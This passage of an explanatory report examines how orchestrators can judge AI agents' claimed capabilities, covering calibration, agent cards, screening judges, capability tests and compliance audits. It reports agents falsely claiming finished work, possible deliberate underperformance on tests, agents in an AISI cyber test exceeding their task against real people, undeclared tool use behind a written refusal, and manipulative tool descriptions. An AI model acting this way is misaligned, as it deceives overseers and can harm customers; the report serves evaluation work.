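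The prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so the reviewer's estimates became more pessimistic but no better at distinguishing the two. The other two models' estimates dropped more for bad patches, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, these improvements could be due to chance.

Newer models show the same difference between pessimism and discrimination. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured how often models acting as reviewers accepted wrong work and rejected correct work. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong work and rejected 8% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong work, but it also rejected 58% of the correct work. Opus 5.5's rejection rate was 15 percentage points higher for wrong work than for correct work, while Astra's was only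 about 1 point higher. A retailer that saw only Astra's high rejection rate might take it for a careful reviewer, even though its verdicts contained almost no information about which work was wrong.

### Correcting estimates with known outcomes

If someone has recorded how an agent's past estimates turned out, they can correct its future ones. In the example of the 30 bugs, the retailer could read "95%" as 90%, "85%" as 50% and "75%" as 10%. The calibration error on those bugs would fall to zero, but the AUROC would stay at 0.86 because the order of the bugs would not change.

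Platt scaling adjusts a model's estimates with a smooth curve fitted to past estimates and outcomes. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of finished patches, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 under the bug-finding prompt. But rescaling didn't change the order of the patches, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. Because the estimates did so little to separate successful patches from failed ones, a well-calibrated estimate for most patches has to be close to the model's overall success rate of 35%. The retailer could have learned that rate by counting successes.

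Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, found much the same with a measure of confidence based on the probabilities a model assigns to the words it generates. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a simple rescaling cut the calibration error from 0.424 to 0.139, but AUROC barely changed (0.614 to 0.610). They then trained a small statistical model on 48 features of these probabilities, such as how the probabilities changed from step to step over a run, and it reached an AUROC of 0.706 with a calibration error of 0.102.

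Known outcomes can therefore also improve discrimination, if the correction uses more than a single stated number. An orchestrator hiring another company's agent would rarely have that extra information. Matsnev notes that most commercial services don't reveal word probabilities or a model's internal states, and that sampling many answers at every step is usually too slow and expensive. The orchestrator is left with asking the agent and recording how its answers turn out.

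Matsnev also recommends asking two questions instead of one, because an agent may be unsure either because the work is hard or because the request is vague. If the retailer hasn't said which invoices the billing job should cover, a low estimate might call for a clearer request rather than a better agent.

A correction also applies only to the kind of work it came from. If the repair agent fixes half of the medium bugs in one company's web service when it predicts 85%, the same prediction may correspond to a quite different success rate on payment systems, or after the provider changes the model.

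### Missing tools and unfinished work

To judge its chances of completing a task, an agent has to recognise what the task requires. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) introduces KAware, a benchmark of 1,076 tasks that tests whether agents recognise when they need an outside tool. Some tasks need tools, for example to get live data. Others, such as translation, need only the model's own abilities, and some need both. The researchers first asked each of 18 models which tools a task required, without letting it do the task. Separately, they let the model work freely and recorded which tools it used.

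The score is the number of tools on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of the two lists. A model that names the two tools it needs plus one it doesn't scores two thirds. If the task needs no tools, naming even one scores zero.

On tasks that needed tools throughout, every model scored at least 96 out of 100 for naming the right tools, but scores for using them ranged from 56 to 97. On tasks that needed no tools, scores for recognising this ranged from 8 to 94, and no model scored above 59 for acting accordingly. On 42% of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning correctly judged that it needed no tool and then used one anyway.

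An unnecessary tool call often doesn't harm the result. Qwen3-Max completed 96% of the tasks that needed no tools, although it scored only 13 for recognising that they needed none. But each unnecessary call takes time, costs money, and in a billing system may access data the task didn't need.

KAware may be biased towards GPT-5, which helped create the tasks and had the best score for recognising that a task needed no tools. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on 96% of 141 sampled tasks, which makes large labelling errors unlikely but doesn't rule out a small advantage for GPT-5.

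The danger is greater when the agent lacks a tool it needs. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) reports that current agents often continue a task when they lack a critical capability. The models best at completing tasks were not always best at spotting impossible ones. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) separates recognising that a task can't be done from acting on that judgement, since an agent may recognise the limit and continue anyway. If the repair agent had no access to the payment database, the orchestrator couldn't count on it to stop and report the problem.

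Agents also claim to have finished work they haven't. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a coding agent carried out tasks in business-management software and almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, poor or wrong. The paper links this to the feedback the agent received, since a misspelled field name produced an error message but a breach of company policy usually didn't. In one case the agent invented a rule requiring damaged LED boards to go in the fridge and wrote working code to follow it.

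*sudo L7* (2026) found a similar failure in a newer model. Claude Opus 5.5 began a report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" although known labelling problems remained. Claude Sonnet 5.5 repaired less of the same system, but it described the one bug it had fixed, listed the checks it had added, and explained what it couldn't fix without the real data. Opus failed the benchmark because of its report, even though it had made more repairs than Sonnet. A false claim of success could be worse for the retailer than an honestly reported partial repair, because nobody would look for the remaining faults.

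### Does an agent have inside knowledge?

Measurements so far suggest that an agent's reports about its own abilities are often unreliable. But these reports may still be useful, because a model's answers come from internal calculations that outsiders don't normally see. The repair agent's model might, for instance, have some internal sign that it is unfamiliar with the payment library in the billing code. If that sign affected the agent's estimate, the orchestrator would lose information by ignoring the estimate.

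Researchers test a model's self-knowledge by comparing its predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same information. The first model was better than the second at predicting the first model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares explanations instead, and reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger.

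*Would this change your answer?* (2026), however, found that two small models had no advantage in making predictions about themselves. Each was trained on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model's predictions about the other were as accurate as the other's predictions about itself.

Researchers also disagree about what a positive result shows. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make one a poor judge of the other. A model may predict itself well because no other model resembles it as closely. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) adds that a rival model trained on limited data is a weak comparison, and compares models with a baseline built from other models' behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict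 themselves better than they predict others, but doesn't take this as proof that they observe their own processing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed.

The more important distinction for the orchestrator is between predicting what a model will do and predicting whether it will be right. The repair agent might predict exactly which patch it would write but fail to predict whether that patch would charge customers twice. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested predictions of correctness directly and found that models had no consistent advantage in judging themselves, with or without special training.

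In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied models' internal states instead of asking the models about their abilities. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal state or another model's as it read the same question. Overall, the model's own state gave little or no advantage. The researchers suspected that this was because models tend to get the same questions right. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

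They therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Among these, a model's own state gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematical ones. A model may thus have some private information about whether it remembers a fact. They did not test code, but code repair involves a good deal of reasoning, as mathematics does, so the advantage may not extend to it. Even for facts, the information was in the model's internal state, and the model might not express it when asked.

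Much of the information in an agent's self-report may also be available to an outside observer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) studied two small agents in a simulated household. In the first three steps of a task, their confidence separated easy tasks from hard ones well, with AUROCs of about 0.83. When the researchers compared several attempts at the same task, the figures fell to 0.61 and 0.46. Over whole runs, the number of steps an agent had taken was a better predictor of which attempts would succeed than its stated confidence.

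Agents' estimates of their own working time also seem to depend on outside evidence. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how long tasks would take and, afterwards, how long they had taken. The forecasts were mostly too high, so these agents were not optimistic about everything. When the researchers removed clues about time from the record of a run, the typical error in the after-the-fact estimates was nearly twice as large for Fable, two and a half times as large for Astra and five times as large for Sol. The agents had apparently been reading the time from the record, which an outsider could also have done.

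The repair agent's estimates are still somewhat useful to the retailer. If it has fifty bugs waiting, it can start with those the agent rates highest, have its own engineers or tests check each patch, and record the results next to the estimates. After enough jobs of the same kind, it will know how often patches the agent rated at "90%" have worked. It has no such record for the billing bug, so the orchestrator shouldn't treat the agent's "90%" as a nine in ten chance that the patch will work.

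## Declarations made to win work

Unlike the models in those experiments, the repair agent's provider gains from being believed. It earns a fee if the orchestrator picks its agent, and adding another skill to the card costs nothing.

Suppose the orchestrator finds 100 coding agents and needs one that can repair bugs in payment systems. With invented numbers, 40 of them can do this and 60 can't:

| | Provider claims the skill | Provider says the agent lacks it |
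|---|---|---|
| 40 able agents | 39 | 1 |
| 60 unable agents | 51 | 9 |

If the orchestrator picked at random from all 100 agents, it would get an able one 40% of the time. Picking only from the 90 whose providers claim the skill would raise that to 43% (39 out of 90). The claim barely improves the choice because providers make it almost as often for agents that lack the skill as for agents that have it.

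Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and doesn't bind the sender. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages can be credible but don't generally work well. How much a message reveals depends on how far the sender and receiver want the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both, and shows that the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

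For example, suppose an agent's skill is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The orchestrator wants to give the agent jobs that match its skill. The provider wants jobs 0.1 harder, because they pay more. Each side is worse off the further a job is from its ideal. If the orchestrator believed the exact figures providers declared, every provider would exaggerate.

Two rough labels can still work, such as "basic" for a skill below 0.3 and "advanced" for a skill above it. The orchestrator gives each group jobs at the middle of its range, which is 0.15 for basic agents and 0.65 for advanced ones. A provider whose agent is at exactly 0.3 wants a job at 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it doesn't care which label it uses. Providers with agents below 0.3 do better with "basic" and those with agents above 0.3 do better with "advanced", so nobody has a reason to lie. If providers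 wanted jobs at least 0.25 above their agents' skill, even two labels would fail.

The repair agent's provider may want every job that pays, and then no label for skill would be credible. But if the provider is paid only for finished work, it gains nothing from jobs that its agent can't attempt, such as translating a contract. A card is therefore a better guide to what kind of work an agent does than to how well the agent does it.

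*Sorting through Cheap Talk* describes an experiment in a large online labour market, where employers could state how willing they were to pay for more experienced workers. Job-seekers used these statements to decide where to apply and what wage to ask for. Employers had a reason to be honest, because overstating their willingness to pay would have attracted expensive applicants they didn't want. But a provider that overstates its agent's skill may get more work.

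### Making false claims expensive

A claim is more informative if making it falsely costs more than making it truthfully. The standard example, which *Signaling Games* (2007) credits to the economist Spence, is an able worker who invests in education to stand out from less skilled ones. The employer can see the education but not the ability. The signal works if less skilled workers would find the same education too costly.

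A deposit could do the same job for repair agents. Suppose a provider earns $100 for attempting a repair but loses a deposit of D dollars if the patch fails. An able agent fails 10% of the time and an unable one 70%, so their providers can expect to earn:

able agent: 100 − 0.1 × D

unable agent: 100 − 0.7 × D

With a deposit of $200, the able agent's provider expects to earn $80 and the other expects to lose $40, so only the first should take the job. The same is true of any deposit between about $143 and $1,000. With a smaller deposit, both providers would take the job, and with a larger one neither would. A $50 listing fee wouldn't deter either provider, because both would still expect to earn $50 after paying it.

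The deposit works only if providers know how often their agents fail. A provider that honestly overestimates its agent would put up the money and lose it, and the retailer would be left with a broken billing system. Someone both sides trust also has to decide whether a patch failed, and a small firm with a good agent may not have $200 to put down for every job.

A signature on the card doesn't have this effect by itself, since a firm can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. The signature becomes useful once there is a penalty, because the retailer can use it to prove which firm made the promise and should lose its deposit.

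Verifiable evidence would help more. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a sender can withhold information but not lie. If orchestrators could check every published pass rate, providers with good results would want to publish theirs, and an agent with no published rate would look suspicious. At present, orchestrators can infer very little from a missing pass rate, because cards have no field for it.

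The threat of losing future work can also discourage false claims. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes systems in which agents bid for a job by stating how confident they are that they can do it well. Because models often overestimate their abilities, the guide recommends also considering each agent's success rate on similar tasks.

In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) simulated a market that ignored self-descriptions. A platform awarded jobs based on price and a reputation earned from past performance, with some randomness, and nobody could see an agent's actual skill. In each round, an agent could either bid for work or train to improve. When pay depended on the quality of the work instead of a flat fee, agents trained more and the market produced more value.

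Under flat fees, a poor reputation didn't prevent high earnings. GPT-5 spent 2% of its rounds training and had an average reputation of 2.80 out of 5, but it won 14.2% of the market. Gemini 2.5 Flash spent 13% training and had a higher reputation, 3.36, but it won 10.9% of the market and earned less. A real provider might also escape a bad reputation by registering under a new name, which would be a problem for any registry that keeps such scores.

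### Admissions and convenient denials

In the example of the 100 coding agents, ten providers say that their agent can't repair payment systems, and nine of them are right. A denial therefore raises the chance that an agent can't do the work from 60% to 90%, while a claim that it can raises the chance that it is able by only three points. Providers of able agents have little reason to turn away paid work, so false denials are rare.

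An agent's card may still admit a weakness the agent doesn't have. The provider may want to avoid legal liability for payment systems, or the agent may misjudge what it can do. To make its other claims look honest, a provider may also admit a weakness that will lose it little business. The orchestrator should therefore believe the admission about payment systems without trusting the rest of the card more. If the admission is wrong, the orchestrator loses one candidate, but a false claim to the same skill could result in double charges to customers.

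The incentive reverses when the provider would rather not be found to have a capability. Suppose the retailer asks whether the repair agent could get around its access limits and read stored card numbers. Answering "yes" might lose the provider the job, so providers of safe and unsafe agents alike would answer "no". A "yes" would be the admission against interest. Testing may not settle the question either, since an agent might deliberately underperform on such a test.

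A capability that would embarrass one provider can be a selling point for another. A firm that sells security testing, for example, would advertise an agent that can get around access limits. To decide how far to trust an answer, the orchestrator has to consider what the provider gains by giving it to that customer.

### How descriptions change what models choose

Language models often give great weight to unsupported praise in a card, although a reader who followed this reasoning would give it little. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models 258 requests that a single software tool could handle. For each request, they offered two copies of the tool that differed only in their descriptions, and they tested both orders.

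Adding one sentence changed most choices. GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool with the extra sentence in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were 66.9% and 8.5%. With several changes combined, both models used the edited tool more than eleven times as often as the original. Other changes had much weaker effects, and some that influenced GPT-4.1 made almost no difference to Qwen.

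In a larger comparison of ten models, o4-mini was the most sensitive, even though it was trained to reason before answering. It used the tools with one kind of edit about 17 times as often as the competing tools, so reasoning didn't protect it from being swayed.

The order of the list also strongly affected which tool the models used. When the two descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen never used the second one correctly. Running each request in both orders stopped this order effect from favouring the edited description.

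*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found less effect from promotional language. The study gave seven models ten groups of five online services that could do the same job, with 100 requests per group. The models chose some services more often than others. An equal split among the five would have required moving between 25% and 37% of the choices to a different service, depending on the model.

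How closely a service's description matched the request was the best predictor of whether a model chose it, while promotional wording had little consistent influence. But the measured features explained less than 40% of the variation in choices. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular services in each group, Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices shifted considerably, but the size of the shift varied widely between groups.

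The two results are compatible. Faghih and colleagues made the wording the only difference between two tools, so it could determine which one was chosen. Blankenstein and colleagues compared 50 existing descriptions that also differed in relevance, which may have mattered more than any praise in them. With only 50 services, they could also have missed a modest effect.

Blankenstein and colleagues reduced the bias by having a small model list the services that could do a job and then choosing one at random. The small model almost never listed an unsuitable service, although it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. This method would stop the repair agent with the most boastful description from winning every time. But an agent that falsely claimed the right skill might still get onto the list, because the small model also relies on descriptions.

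The wording of a tool's description can matter even when the tool has no competitor. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports how often three small models used a tool for graph problems when its description was worded in three different ways. Phi-4 used the tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of attempts, depending on the wording, while Llama 3.1 8B varied only between 79% and 87%.

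Most of these models are old, and choosing a tool is simpler than hiring an agent. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) covers agents and newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that swapping agents' model-family labels nearly tripled how often orchestrators got a risky response.

Competition may also make descriptions less accurate without anyone deciding to lie. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write sales pitches for electronics. Simulated customers chose between pairs of pitches for the same product, and the researchers used two methods to train each model on the winning pitches. GPT-4o then checked new pitches against the product descriptions.

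Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.41% or 2.60%, depending on the method, and Qwen's rose from 0.91% to 1.27% or 1.43%. That is at most about five more misleading pitches per thousand. Llama's trained versions won about 56% of contests against the untrained model, but Qwen's won barely more than half. Qwen's pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales. A provider that kept rewriting its card to attract more jobs could cause a similar drift, though the pitches in this experiment were not for agents.

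### What a reader of the card can catch

Before considering an agent, an orchestrator could have another model inspect the agent's card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built such a screening system, SECCARD, which combines fixed rules with a language model acting as a judge. They tested the judges on 310 live cards, which two annotators had labelled from the text alone as benign (282), suspicious (27) or malicious (1). The annotators initially agreed on 300 cards, and all ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious.

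The researchers gave nine models the same instructions and compared their verdicts with the labels. They also tested the models on 260 invented cards, all written to be suspicious or malicious.

| Judge | Real suspicious or malicious cards caught (of 28) | Benign cards wrongly flagged (of 282) | Invented bad cards caught (of 260) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 81.5% |
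| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 25.8% |

Phi-4 caught all 28 bad cards but also flagged 131 benign ones, so more than four in five of its warnings were false. GPT-5.5 missed three bad cards and flagged 14 benign ones. An orchestrator that used Phi-4 would turn away nearly half of the agents with benign cards. One that used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite would turn away almost none of them but would miss five bad cards.

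The results for the invented cards are harder to interpret. That set contained no benign cards, so a judge that called every card malicious would have scored 100%. The scoring was also stricter, because a judge got no credit for calling a malicious card merely suspicious. This may partly explain why Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo did so much worse on these cards than on the real ones.

A third test included 60 benign cards from the live collection for comparison with ten altered versions of each. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the originals. Across all nine judges, the share caught ranged from 33.7% to 97.0%, and the share wrongly flagged from 0% to 26.7%.

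GPT-5.5 caught 98% of the altered cards that misrepresented the agent's skills, and Mistral Nemo caught 13%. But a judge that sees only the card can't catch a false claim unless something in the text suggests it is false. If two providers publish the same plain sentence about repairing payment systems and only one of their agents can do the work, the judge has no way to tell which one.

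## How an outside test of a claimed capability is run

An evaluator can tell those two agents apart by giving both the same broken payment code and checking their repairs. If the retailer asks her to test the repair agent, she has to define a successful repair, find bugs the agent hasn't seen, and set the tools and time it may use. She then runs the agent, scores its patches, works out how much luck could have affected the score, and signs the result.

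### Choosing the pass mark and the bugs

The card's claim, "fix code", is too vague for any test result to contradict, so the evaluator starts from the narrower claim about version 2.3 and single-function bugs, with a thirty-minute limit, no internet access and a pass mark of 80 in 100. For each bug, she needs a test that fails because of the bug and passes once the code is correct.

She should decide how to handle awkward cases before she sees any patches. The agent might delete the failing test instead of repairing the code, or deliver a good patch after thirty-one minutes. Her server might crash halfway through a run. She could count the first two as failures and repeat the third. If she decided after seeing the results, she might shift the score by several points without noticing.

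She also has to decide whether the 80% refers to the score on her bugs or to the agent's long-run success rate on bugs of this kind. The retailer cares about the long-run rate, which a short test estimates only roughly. An agent that repairs 75% of such bugs in the long run would still repair at least 16 out of 20, or 80%, in about 41% of tests.

The bugs used in the test should be a random sample of the class that the claim covers. A test on twenty bugs from one company's website would mostly measure how well the agent does on that website. If the bugs are public, their fixes may also be in the training data of the agent's model.

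The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, used both public and private tasks to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are public, DeepSeek V4 solved 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On PortBench, a private benchmark in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Opus 60%. The gap might be 16 points on PortBench and only 5 on SWE-bench Verified because of familiarity with the public tasks, or because the two benchmarks test different kinds of work.

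DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, on benchmarks it selected. CAISI tested the model and found it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek V4 did well. The repair agent's provider is under no such restriction and could test the agent on ten collections of old bugs, then publish only the best two scores.

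### Tools, time and scoring

The repair agent might do much worse with five minutes per bug, or without a program for running tests. The evaluator therefore records the tools, the time limit, the number of attempts and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model may process. CAISI ran its agent tests with the same standard agent software and fixed token limits for all models. It notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token limits. CAISI's 74% for DeepSeek V4 can therefore be compared with its 79% for Opus, but not necessarily with other testers' figures for either model.

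An evaluator can also underrate an agent by setting it up badly. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of science questions. The evaluator could run a similar check with a few of the provider's old bugs. If the provider says the agent fixed them but she can't get it to, she should look for a mistake in her setup before going further.

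The ban on internet access stops the agent from looking up a published fix, and it also protects outsiders. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents with internet access had gone beyond their task during one of its cyber tests and taken sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. A code-repair test needs similar care, because a bad patch might charge real customers if the evaluator's copy of the billing system could still reach the payment network.

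The tester gives the agent each bug in a fresh copy of the system, so that changes made for one bug can't affect the next, and saves the agent's commands as well as its patches. A program can score the repairs by running the tests. Other skills, such as writing a clear report, need a person or a language model as judge, and judges make mistakes. It helps if a judge has to give reasons that someone else can check. *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes automated judges that compare each citation in an agent's report with its source, apply a fixed rubric and return a verdict with reasons. NIST calls these judges "probes", although they check the agent's output during or after its work and don't set it tasks.

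### What 19 passes out of 20 can show

An evaluator tests a repair agent on 20 bugs, and it fixes 19, a score of 95%. But she could have drawn an easy set by chance. A confidence interval gives a range of long-run success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If she calculated 95% confidence intervals for many such tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The simplest formula for such an interval fails here, because it gives a range of 85% to 105%. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values and works better for small samples:

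[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of bugs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.95 and n = 20, this comes to (1.046 ± 0.135) / 1.192, or about 76% to 99%.

| Bugs repaired | Pass rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| 84 of 100 | 84% | 76% to 90% |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 89% to 98% |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91% to 97% |

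The intervals for 19 out of 20 and for the earlier example of 84 out of 100 both start at 76%, so a buyer who worries about the worst plausible case has no reason to prefer the first result. Neither result establishes the claimed long-run rate of at least 80%. For the whole interval to lie above 80%, the agent would have to repair all 20 bugs in the short test, or 88 in a test of 100.

Running an agent repeatedly on the same bugs is a poor substitute for testing it on more bugs. Five attempts at each of 20 bugs give 100 runs, which measure how consistent the agent is on those 20. But if it always repairs 19 of them and always fails on the last, the extra 80 runs add almost no information about how it will do on other bugs, and a confidence interval calculated as if the 100 runs were independent would be too narrow.

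The pass rate also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. The one failed patch might have left the billing job broken, which an engineer would notice the next morning, or it might have made the job run and charge some customers twice. The retailer would accept the first kind of failure now and then but wants the second to be extremely rare, and the evaluator needs far more runs to check that it is.

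If a proportion f of an agent's patches cause double charges, the chance of seeing none in n patches is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record satisfies

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

For small f, this gives f ≈ 3/n. After 20 patches without a double charge, the true rate could still be as high as about 15% (14% if she solves the equation exactly). She needs about 300 clean patches to rule out a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

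Even a good agent may not manage 300 clean patches in a row. If one patch in 200 caused a double charge, the agent would be well within a 1% limit but would have only a 22% chance of getting through 300 patches without one. The evaluator can allow for this by planning a longer test, since one double charge in about 475 patches is as good evidence that the agent meets the limit as none in 300.

Such numbers are very hard to reach with long tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, had 228 tasks in the set it introduced in January 2026. METR (2026) reports that 31 of them take a skilled person eight hours or more, and that it had times from people who had done the task for only five of those. Doubling the number of long tasks had narrowed its estimates, but the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central figure. METR's *Task-Completion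 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation doesn't report the length of task that agents complete 99% of the time because it would need many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

### Signing the result

The evaluator can now sign the score, the interval, the list of conditions and the records of the 20 runs as a credential. *AgentDID* (2026) gives an example of a credential that contains the name and version of a benchmark, an overall score of 0.785 out of 1, four partial scores, a link to the full report and a hash of the test data.

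The overall score in the example is the unweighted average of four partial scores, which range from 0.68 for working with an operating system to 0.89 for lateral thinking. An orchestrator that needs code repaired should probably look at the operating-system score. The example credential doesn't give the number of tasks, an interval, or the tools and budget, so the orchestrator would have to look for them in the report. The evaluator could include all of these in the signed part, along with the agent's version and a description of the failed patch.

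### A single question with a known answer

In *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) propose a test that takes much less work. ANS would be a registry, modelled on the internet's domain name system, where agents could search for one another by capability. In the paper's example, an agent claims that it can do sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral) with a certain accuracy. The registry sends it a text with a known sentiment, and the agent returns a label and a confidence score. If the label is right and the confidence fits the claimed accuracy, the registry treats the capability as validated "for that specific challenge".

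That restriction is necessary because an agent picking one of the three labels at random would pass a third of the time. The confidence score adds little, since an agent that claims 95% accuracy can return "95%" with every answer. Five correct answers in a row would nearly rule out random guessing, which would succeed once in 243 tries, but an agent that was right only 70% of the time would still get all five right 17% of the time.

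One wrong answer also proves little, because an agent that really is 95% accurate gets one text in twenty wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that the registry respond to a failure by issuing more challenges or even revoking the agent's registration. More challenges seem the better first step, since a registry that removed agents after one mistake would eventually remove nearly all of them.

The registry would also repeat challenges over time, for example after a change to the agent's code, and keep a history of the results. Twenty results amount to a test with twenty tasks, as long as the texts are new each time and the agent stays the same. This is easy to do for a classifier, but testing code repair this way would require a supply of unpublished bugs and somewhere safe to run the patches.

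ANS would combine these challenges with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. For instance, an agent could prove that it has access to a database of patients without showing any records. This works for access because the agent either has it or lacks it when it makes the proof. But to find out how often the repair agent will succeed on bugs it hasn't seen, someone has to test it on a sample of bugs.

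*TessIndex* (2026) proposes another registry, in which an agent earns "Verified" status by completing an example task. The agent runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which program ran there, and its outputs are checked against published rules. The status is meant to show that the agent can produce outputs of a checkable kind. But because there is only one example task, a repair agent that fixes half of all bugs would have a 50% chance of earning it.

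### Does the agent keep to its card?

A competent agent can still cause trouble by taking on work or using tools that its card doesn't mention. The open-source program AgentTrust tests for this. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) explains it with a weather agent whose card lists one skill, looking up current conditions in cities.

AgentTrust reads the card and writes three kinds of probe. Some are clearly within the agent's scope, such as "What's the weather in Paris?" Others are clearly outside it, such as a request to schedule a meeting, which the agent should refuse. The rest are borderline. "How much snow did Boston get last winter?" is about weather, but the card offers only current conditions.

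A language model scores each written answer from 0 to 1 for compliance, with separate criteria for each kind of probe. If the tester has access to the agent's logs, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent called. It uses the in-scope probes to find which tools the agent normally calls, and a language model judges whether each tool fits a skill on the card.

The logs can lower a score but never raise it. The table applies Red Hat's rules to four requests, with invented scores for the answers:

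| Request | What the agent does | Score for the answer | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather in Paris | Calls its weather tool and reports the result | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hiking trails near Denver | Calls its weather tool and recommends trails | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Schedule a meeting | Calls a tool that isn't on its card, then politely refuses | 1.0 | 0 |
| The weather in Tokyo | Describes the usual climate without calling a tool | 0.7 | 0 |

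Red Hat calls the Denver case scope leakage. The agent should have refused, but it loses only half its score because it was entitled to have the tool it used. In the meeting request, the agent's actions contradict its written refusal, which Red Hat calls behavioural-textual divergence. Someone who read only the refusal would give it full marks. AgentTrust penalises this most heavily, reducing the agent's score for the entire test to zero after one call to an undeclared tool. The Tokyo case is parametric override, in which the model answers from its training although the card implies live data.

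These scores measure whether an agent keeps to its declaration, not how well it does the work. Red Hat's description mentions no check of the reported temperature against the actual weather. AgentTrust also leaves out any probe on which a tool returns an error, because it treats the error as a fault in the service behind the agent. A weather agent could therefore get an excellent score even if its data source was down half the time.

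The score also depends on how the provider words the card. The weather agent's card is narrow, so it's easy to write requests just outside it. The repair agent's card lists "fix code", so it's hard to tell whether rewriting a slow function or adding a missing feature would be out of scope. A provider could make the test easier to pass by declaring more on the card.

For the billing bug, the retailer would want both kinds of test. AgentTrust might reveal that the repair agent opens customer records when it should be editing a function. The evaluator's test on 20 bugs shows whether the function works after the repair.

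Red Hat says that violations occur mostly on requests near the edge of the declared scope, such as a question about the UV index. It doesn't say how many agents or probes this finding is based on, or how often the judging model is wrong. It warns that a judge and an agent based on similar models may share weaknesses, and that the probes may never trigger the rarely used tools of a complex agent. So far AgentTrust tests only single exchanges, whereas a repair can take dozens of steps.

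AgentTrust detects answers from memory because they depart from the agent's usual pattern of tool calls. An agent that answered every weather question from memory would have no such pattern, so AgentTrust might miss it. And when the agent runs on the provider's computers, the logs also come from the provider, so the tester has to trust that they're complete.

### Asking directly and setting a task

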